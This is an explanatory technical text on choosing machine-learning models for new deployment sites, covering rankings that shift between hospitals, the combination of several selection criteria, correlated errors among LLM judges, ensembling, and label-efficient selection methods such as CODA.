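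They fine-tuned 11 pretrained image networks on data from a Norwegian hospital, then tested them on held-out Norwegian data, images from a hospital in Delhi and images from two German clinics. Each network's score was its macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each category and gives all eight categories equal weight. The table shows how three of the networks ranked.

| Network | Norway | Delhi | Germany |
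|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 1st | 5th | 1st |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 7th | 1st | 9th |
| FocalNet-Base | 8th | 4th | 2nd |

The Norwegian ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the German ranking but only 0.19 with the Delhi ranking. The correlation between the Delhi and German rankings was 0.26. A team choosing a network for Germany would have picked the ninth best of the 11 if it had used the labelled images from Delhi, and the best if it had used held-out Norwegian data.

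With only 11 networks, these correlations are very uncertain. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.15 to 0.9 for the first and −0.5 to 0.7 for the second, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Even the rankings from the two halves of the Norwegian data, each used once for training and once for testing, correlated at only 0.57.

In a second experiment, Hanson and Jha trained 11 versions of two networks on a mixed collection of images and compared their rankings in Delhi and Germany. The correlation between the rankings was −0.21, but the version that did best in Delhi came second in Germany. Its normalized regret in Germany was 0.31, compared with an average of 0.45 for a random choice. A weak or negative correlation across a pool of models therefore doesn't always make the top-ranked model a bad choice.

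Labelled data from the deployment site removes the need to use another site as a stand-in, but estimates from a small labelled set are noisy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried limiting the size of the labelled test-domain set in DomainBed and found that the results varied too much to use. If two models have similar accuracy and disagree on a share $d$ of inputs, the standard error of their measured difference in accuracy on $n$ examples is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d=0.1$, a team needs about 1,000 examples to bring this down to one percentage point. The team only has to label the 100 or so examples on which the models disagree, because when the models give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong.

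## Does using several criteria lead to better choices?

Using several criteria can lead to a better choice than using one if they fail for different reasons. In the few direct tests, a combination sometimes beat the best single criterion by a few percentage points and sometimes did worse than one good criterion alone.

Nakai and colleagues recommended using several measures in an early version of their benchmark paper, a preprint from February 2026. They argued that every measure has blind spots, so using a wide range of measures limits the harm any one of them can cause. They did not test this, because they never chose a model using a combination of measures. In the reviewed version, they instead advise teams to check each measure on the kind of shift those teams expect.

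The reviewed version also reports how well single measures worked for choosing models for corrupted images. The table gives the normalized regret averaged over 26 candidate pools, where 0 is the best available choice and 1 the worst. The goal was to choose models with a small generalization gap on the shifted data, not high accuracy.

| Way of choosing | Normalized regret |
|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | 0.132 |
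| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 |
| Validation accuracy | 0.178 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.206 |
| Gradient-based measures, family average | 0.221 |
| Calibration measures, family average | 0.223 |
| Information criteria, family average | 0.242 |
| Random choice | 0.394 |
| Validation loss | 0.435 |

A family average here is the mean regret from using each measure in the family on its own to choose a model. A team that picked one measure from the family at random should expect this much regret. Nakai and colleagues warn that the average is not a way of selecting models. A rule that combined the measures' rankings could do better or worse.

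Choosing models by validation accuracy worked fairly well, but choosing by validation loss, computed on the same images, was worse than choosing at random. A long list of reasonable criteria can therefore include a harmful one. The measures also tended to fail on the same comparisons. For one architecture, many of them ranked networks no better than chance when only the learning rate differed, but did much better when only the weight decay differed. Using more measures doesn't help much with comparisons that most of them get wrong.

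### When errors cancel

Suppose that each of $k$ measures estimates a model's error on shifted data, that each estimate is off by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two of these mistakes have correlation $r$. The average of the estimates then has variance

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\big(k\sigma^2+k(k-1)r\sigma^2\big)=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

Averaging five measures leaves 20% of the variance if $r=0$ but 84% if $r=0.8$. Adding measures can't bring the remaining share below $r$, so at $r=0.8$ even a hundred measures leave 80%. Averaging $k$ measures reduces the variance as much as averaging $k/(1+(k-1)r)$ independent ones, which is 1.2 for five measures at $r=0.8$.

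The relevant correlation, $r$, is between the measures' mistakes. Two accurate measures agree because both are right, so a team can't find $r$ just by comparing the measures on its own candidates. It also needs to know how some models performed after a shift.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured $r$ for language models that act as judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second dataset, the vote did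 clearly worse than the best judge, at 77.7% against 84.2%.

Judges from different companies can still make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested a GPT, a Claude and a Grok model on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Each model was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Part of such a correlation may come from pairs that are hard for every judge. On this dataset, however, adjusting for difficulty, as measured by weaker models, hardly changed the correlation among frontier models.

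Correlations among generalization measures may differ from those among language models. But the same problem appeared in the CLIP experiments, where nearly all the correlations between twelve versions of sharpness and error on shifted data were negative. If the learning rate caused that reversal, a thirteenth version would probably reverse too. Accuracy on images from another source is a better addition because it doesn't depend on the same link between flatness and the learning rate. A team needs criteria that fail for different reasons, and having different names doesn't guarantee that.

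Averaging can even make a shared reversal worse because, like extra validation data, it reduces the noise that keeps each measure from closely following a misleading ranking. Suppose five measures each equal in-distribution error plus independent noise, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with that error. Their average has a correlation of 0.86 with it. If in-distribution error correlates at −0.5 with error on the shifted data, each measure alone correlates at −0.30 with the shifted error, but the average correlates at −0.43.

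Weak measures also dilute a good one. Suppose that one measure correlates at 0.8 with performance on shifted data and four others correlate at 0.1, all with independent noise. After rescaling each to the same spread, their sum correlates with performance at only

$$\frac{0.8+4(0.1)}{\sqrt{(0.8+0.4)^2+0.36+4(0.99)}}=0.50.$$

If all five had a correlation of 0.5, the same calculation would give 0.79. So equal weights work well when the measures are about equally good and their errors are independent, but badly when one measure is much better than the rest.

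Hossain and colleagues saw this trade-off among their judges. Adding five weaker models to six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, better than the 90.0% for the six frontier models but worse than the 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok models alone.

### Rules that choose differently

A team with a good set of criteria still has to decide how to combine them. Suppose it has four models and labelled data from its own hospital and two others, B and C, and wants to deploy one of the models at a fourth hospital, D.

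| Model | Own hospital, held out | Hospital B | Hospital C | Sum of ranks | Lower of B and C | Largest regret at B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 96% | 88% | 68% | 6 | 68% | 10 points |
| X | 94% | 80% | 72% | 8 | 72% | 8 points |
| Y | 92% | 82% | 75% | 7 | 75% | 6 points |
| Z | 90% | 76% | 78% | 9 | 76% | 12 points |

W has the lowest sum of ranks on the three accuracies. If the team requires at least 70% accuracy at both outside hospitals and then takes the highest held-out accuracy, it rejects W and gets X. If it compares the lower of each model's accuracies at B and C and picks the highest, it gets Z. If it measures how far each model falls short of the best model at each hospital and picks the one whose larger shortfall is smallest, it gets Y.

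A rank sum ignores the size of differences, so W's first place at its own hospital and at B outweighs its poor result at C. Adding models that nobody would choose can also change which model has the lowest rank sum. If the pool gained two poor models that Y beats on all three criteria, with scores of 89, 75 and 70% and of 88, 74 and 69%, W would fall to sixth place at hospital C and Y would have the lowest rank sum.

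A minimum standard excludes models that fail badly somewhere, however strong they are elsewhere. The level is hard to set, and the choice of model depends on it. The team would choose W at 65%, X at 70%, Y at 74% and Z at 76%.

Choosing by the worst case suits a team that expects hospital D to be at least as difficult as the others. But the most difficult hospital can dominate the choice even if its images are simply harder to classify. In the table, hospital C gives the lower score for three of the four models. Choosing by the shortfall from the best model on the same images corrects for this difference in difficulty. Both rules are sensitive to noise if one of the labelled sets is small.

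A Pareto set avoids weights and thresholds. It contains every model except those for which another model is at least as good on all criteria and better on at least one. Here it would exclude the two poor models but keep W, X, Y and Z, because each beats every other model on at least one criterion. Adding criteria usually makes it harder to exclude models. The set is useful for discarding models, but choosing among the rest requires another method.

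None of these rules is right in general. The team should choose W if hospital D resembles B and Z if it resembles C. Because the rules disagree, the team can see that its choice depends on an assumption about D and that labels from D would be worth collecting. If all the rules had selected the same model, labels would matter less for the choice, unless the criteria shared a weakness.

This freedom makes it harder to evaluate a rule fairly. Five criteria can form 31 subsets, and each subset allows several rules and thresholds. Someone who tries them all after seeing the shifted results will almost certainly find one that looks good. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge a smaller version of this problem in their benchmark. They limited the main comparison to networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, a limit they had not set beforehand. The calibration and gradient-based families were practically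 tied with this limit, but the gradient-based family did better without it.

A team can guard against this by choosing the rule on trusted data before applying it to new data, as Hossain and colleagues recommend for judges. They found that the best rule depended on the pattern of errors. Discounting agreement between judges with correlated errors helped when most judges shared a mistake, while counting only the support from outside a small group helped when the mistakes came from that group. So they used 100 labelled examples from each new dataset to select a rule. On eight collections of factual claims, they chose a plain majority vote every time, so the more elaborate rules gave no benefit.

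### Accuracy and stability together

A criterion from Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, combines two quantities with different weaknesses. One is validation accuracy, and the other is how much a network's internal features change between training domains. For a single feature $\phi$, they define the variation as

$$V(\phi)=\max_y\,\max_{e,e'}\,\rho\big(P(\phi^e\mid y),\,P(\phi^{e'}\mid y)\big),$$

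where $e$ and $e'$ are training domains, $y$ is a label and $\rho$ is a distance between distributions that runs from 0 for identical ones to 1 for ones that don't overlap. A feature that responds to the way staff mark tumour slides would have high variation if each hospital used different marks. A feature that responds to the shape of cells would have low variation if cells with the same label looked alike everywhere.

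The team averages $V$ over all the features of model $f$ to get $V_f$, and picks the model with the highest value of

$$A_{\text{val}}(f)-r_0V_f.$$

Here $A_{\text{val}}$ is validation accuracy. The weight $r_0$ is the standard deviation of validation accuracy divided by the standard deviation of $V_f$, both calculated over models within 10 percentage points of the best validation accuracy. Suppose these standard deviations are 4 points and 0.1, so $r_0$ is 40. A network that relies on the marks, with 95% accuracy and a variation of 0.5, scores 75. A network that ignores the marks, with 90% accuracy and a variation of 0.3, scores 78, so the team picks the second network.

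Low variation would not be enough by itself, because a feature that never responds also has no variation. Using it alone, the team could choose a useless network, much as low activation favoured collapsed networks in the protein experiments.

The theory behind the criterion assumes that an informative feature that is stable across the training domains can't become very unstable in other domains. Ye and colleagues use an expansion function $s$ to limit how much a feature's variation can increase when new domains are added. If the last layer is linear, the increase in the worst domain's error is at most a constant times $s(V)$, where $V$ is the largest variation of any weighted combination of features, with the weights scaled to length 1. The practical criterion replaces this maximum with the average over single features, so the bound does not strictly apply to it.

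They checked the assumption on about two million features from networks trained on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. Some features were stable in training but unstable in new domains, and these distinguished poorly between labels. Once they kept only sufficiently informative features, they could draw a suitable expansion function. This requires labelled data from the new domain, so a team can't do the check before deployment.

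Ye and colleagues tested the criterion on three image collections, each with four domains. They held out one domain at a time, which gave twelve tasks. For each task, they trained 200 networks, using ordinary training and four specialized methods, and compared their criterion with validation accuracy alone.

| Dataset | Chosen by validation accuracy | Chosen by accuracy and variation | Tasks better, worse, tied |
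|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.9% | 86.6% | 4, 0, 0 |
| Office-Home | 67.1% | 68.1% | 3, 1, 0 |
| VLCS | 75.7% | 76.3% | 2, 0, 2 |

The average gain was 1.1 percentage points. More than half of the total gain came from the two tasks in which art was the unseen domain, where accuracy rose by 3.5 and 3.9 points. Each figure comes from a single choice from one pool of models, and tasks within a dataset share most of their training data, so the nine improvements and one loss are weaker evidence than they would be if the experiments were independent.

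The gain is still larger than the about 0.3 points that perfect selection would have added on most of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's datasets. The pools here mixed five training methods and different penalty strengths, which probably gave a good criterion more room to help.

Like leave-one-domain-out validation, the criterion can't detect a spurious feature that behaves the same way in every training domain. In an example from Ye and colleagues, every 0 in the training data has a red background and every 1 has a blue one. Colour therefore predicts the digit perfectly and shows no variation across the training domains, but the colours are swapped in later data.

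### Combining criteria that need no labels

When labels for the new data are missing, teams can combine several scores that don't require labels. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2022) did this for models that detect unusual events in recordings such as heartbeats and server loads. Their most useful scores came from inserting artificial anomalies into the recordings and counting how many each model found. They then combined five such scores by adding up each model's ranks.

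A theorem supports this. If $M$ scores are independent and each orders any two models correctly more often than not, the rank sum puts the two in the wrong order with a probability of at most

$$2\exp(-M\varepsilon^2/2),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed constant. The guarantee improves with every score, but for five scores it falls below 100% only if $\varepsilon$ is above 0.53. Scores that reward the same weakness also violate the assumption of independence.

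The plain rank sum did not do well in the experiments, which compared methods of choosing among 19 models on ten datasets. One method used labels for a fifth of the data.

| Way of choosing | Datasets where it was significantly better than random | Datasets where it was significantly worse than using labels |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the five scores, each used alone | 5 to 8 | 0 |
| Rank sum of all five | 4 | 3 |
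| Rank sum after removing outlying scores | 4 | 2 |
| The one score that best fits the consensus | 7 | 0 |

The combination was therefore less reliable than most of the scores in it. Using the scores' agreement to pick one worked better than adding them all up. Even this result depended partly on labels, because Goswami and colleagues had used labelled results to choose the five scores from 17.

A team could try to learn better weights for its criteria. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) describes a method that fits a linear regression to five signals, including accuracy on the old data and the entropy of predictions on the new data. Fitting the regression requires an earlier task with labels from the new domain. The weights may not suit the next task, since Vedantam and colleagues found that the best way to interpret such measures changed from one domain to another.

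Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, tested a combination that uses the models' predictions. Their networks had trained on labelled scans from one source and unlabelled scans from the place of deployment, and had to recognize Alzheimer's disease in brain scans or pneumonia in chest X-rays. For each task, nine training methods produced 150 checkpoints each. The researchers had 13 scores that need no labels from the new place, and used them in three steps:

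- Within each training method, every score nominates the checkpoint it ranks highest.
- The nominated checkpoints' predicted probabilities are averaged for each new scan, which gives a provisional label.
- The team deploys whichever single checkpoint agrees best with the provisional labels.

With sick and healthy patients weighted equally, the chosen checkpoint averaged 84.5% accuracy across seven tasks, compared with 81.5% for the one picked using the best single score and 90.8% for the best checkpoint in the pool. In one respect, this comparison understates the advantage of using several criteria, because a team would not know beforehand which single score was best.

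Using many scores does not by itself explain the gain. In a further test, each score was used to nominate a checkpoint from any training method, and the result was 81.7%, hardly better than the best single score. Averaging all the checkpoints without using any scores gave 83.0%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that some scores favour methods whose training objective resembles the score's own formula. Nominating checkpoints within each method prevents any one method from dominating the provisional labels.

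*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same group, shows that a score's correlation with accuracy can reverse between training methods or tasks. The study covers eleven tasks and more than 80,000 trained checkpoints. On one task, a score had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with accuracy among checkpoints from one training method and −0.42 among those from another. A different score had a correlation of 0.53 on one task and −0.51 on another with the same training method. Combining scores makes sense here because a team can't tell which one to trust, but some of the combined scores will favor less accurate checkpoints.

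Combining criteria also takes effort that a team might use better elsewhere. *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (2021) found that methods based on agreement between models chose better outlier detectors than random selection, while methods that scored each model by itself did not. But the improvement was too small to justify training a whole pool of detectors, since one standard detector performed about as well and was much faster to train.

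### Using several models at once

A team can also avoid choosing, by deploying several models and averaging their predictions. This is called ensembling. For squared error, it comes with a guarantee that holds on any data. If models predict $f_1,\dots,f_m$ for a case whose true value is $y$, and $\bar f$ is the average prediction, then

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1m\sum_i(f_i-y)^2-\frac1m\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

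The last term can't be negative, so the ensemble's error is never larger than the average error of its members. If two models predict 3 and 5 and the truth is 6, their squared errors are 9 and 1, with an average of 5. The ensemble predicts 4, with a squared error of 4. Measured by squared error, averaging the predictions of all the candidates is therefore never worse than the average result of choosing one at random, while choosing by a reversed measure can be.

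The guarantee does not extend to accuracy. Suppose three classifiers each get a different one of three cases right, and the two that are wrong on each case give the same answer. Each classifier has an accuracy of 33%, but their majority vote is wrong every time. An ensemble can also do worse than its best member and, like weight averaging, it keeps any mistake that its members share.

In the larger study, Xiong and colleagues took the checkpoint that each score ranked highest within each training method and averaged the predictions of all these checkpoints. They also tried labelling a few scans from the new place and choosing the checkpoint that was most accurate on them.

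| Way of deciding | Average accuracy, eleven tasks | Accuracy on the ensemble's worst task |
|---|---|---|
| Best single score, known only afterwards | 78.2% | 74.9% |
| Ensemble | 78.0% | 55.1% |
| Smallest set of labels | 74.8% | 77.1% |
| Largest set of labels | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Best checkpoint in the pool | 84.5% | 82.9% |

The ensemble beat the best single score on eight of the eleven tasks. Its average is lower than that score's because of one task, a transfer between two X-ray collections, where it was barely better than guessing. Xiong and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to poor checkpoints among the members. Without that task, the ensemble would have averaged 80.3% and the best single score 78.5%.

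The labelled sets ranged from 5 to 25 brain scans, or from 1% to 5% of the other images. On all five brain-scan tasks, the ensemble did better than choosing with 25 labelled scans. The results for labels are also slightly optimistic, because the researchers scored the chosen checkpoint on data that included the scans they had used to choose it. But choosing with labels avoided the ensemble's collapse on the X-rays, and even a few labels would have shown that something was wrong.

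Ensembling takes more computation than choosing one model, since the team has to train several and run all of them on every new case. A hospital that can't run several models on every case can use the ensemble only to make provisional labels, then deploy the single model whose predictions best match those labels, as in the seven-task study.

### Labelling the cases where models disagree

Disagreement is most useful when it shows which new labels to collect. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) uses it to select cases for an expert to label. The method, CODA, first averages all the models' predictions to get a provisional label for every case. From these labels it estimates how often each model mistakes each category for each of the others, and then the probability that each model is the best. It selects the case whose label should most reduce the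 uncertainty about which model is best, updates its estimates with the expert's label, and repeats.

With CODA, Kay and colleagues found a model within one percentage point of the best using fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. On 18 of the 26 image and text tasks they tested, CODA had lower regret over the first 100 labels than five other ways of choosing what to label.

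CODA did well on the satellite images and camera-trap photographs but worse than labelling random cases on the lymph-node patches and the online comments. On the comments, one category was much more common than the other, and the model with the highest overall accuracy was right on 98% of the common category but only 54% of the rare one. CODA started by assuming the categories were more balanced than they were, so it undervalued this model. On a grammar task with a similar imbalance, it chose a model that gave the same answer to every sentence.

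Both failures depend on what the team wants. A model that misses almost half of the rare category can have the highest accuracy and still be a poor choice for a website that needs to find toxic comments. A minimum standard for each category would exclude this model, but the team would need to label enough rare cases to check it.
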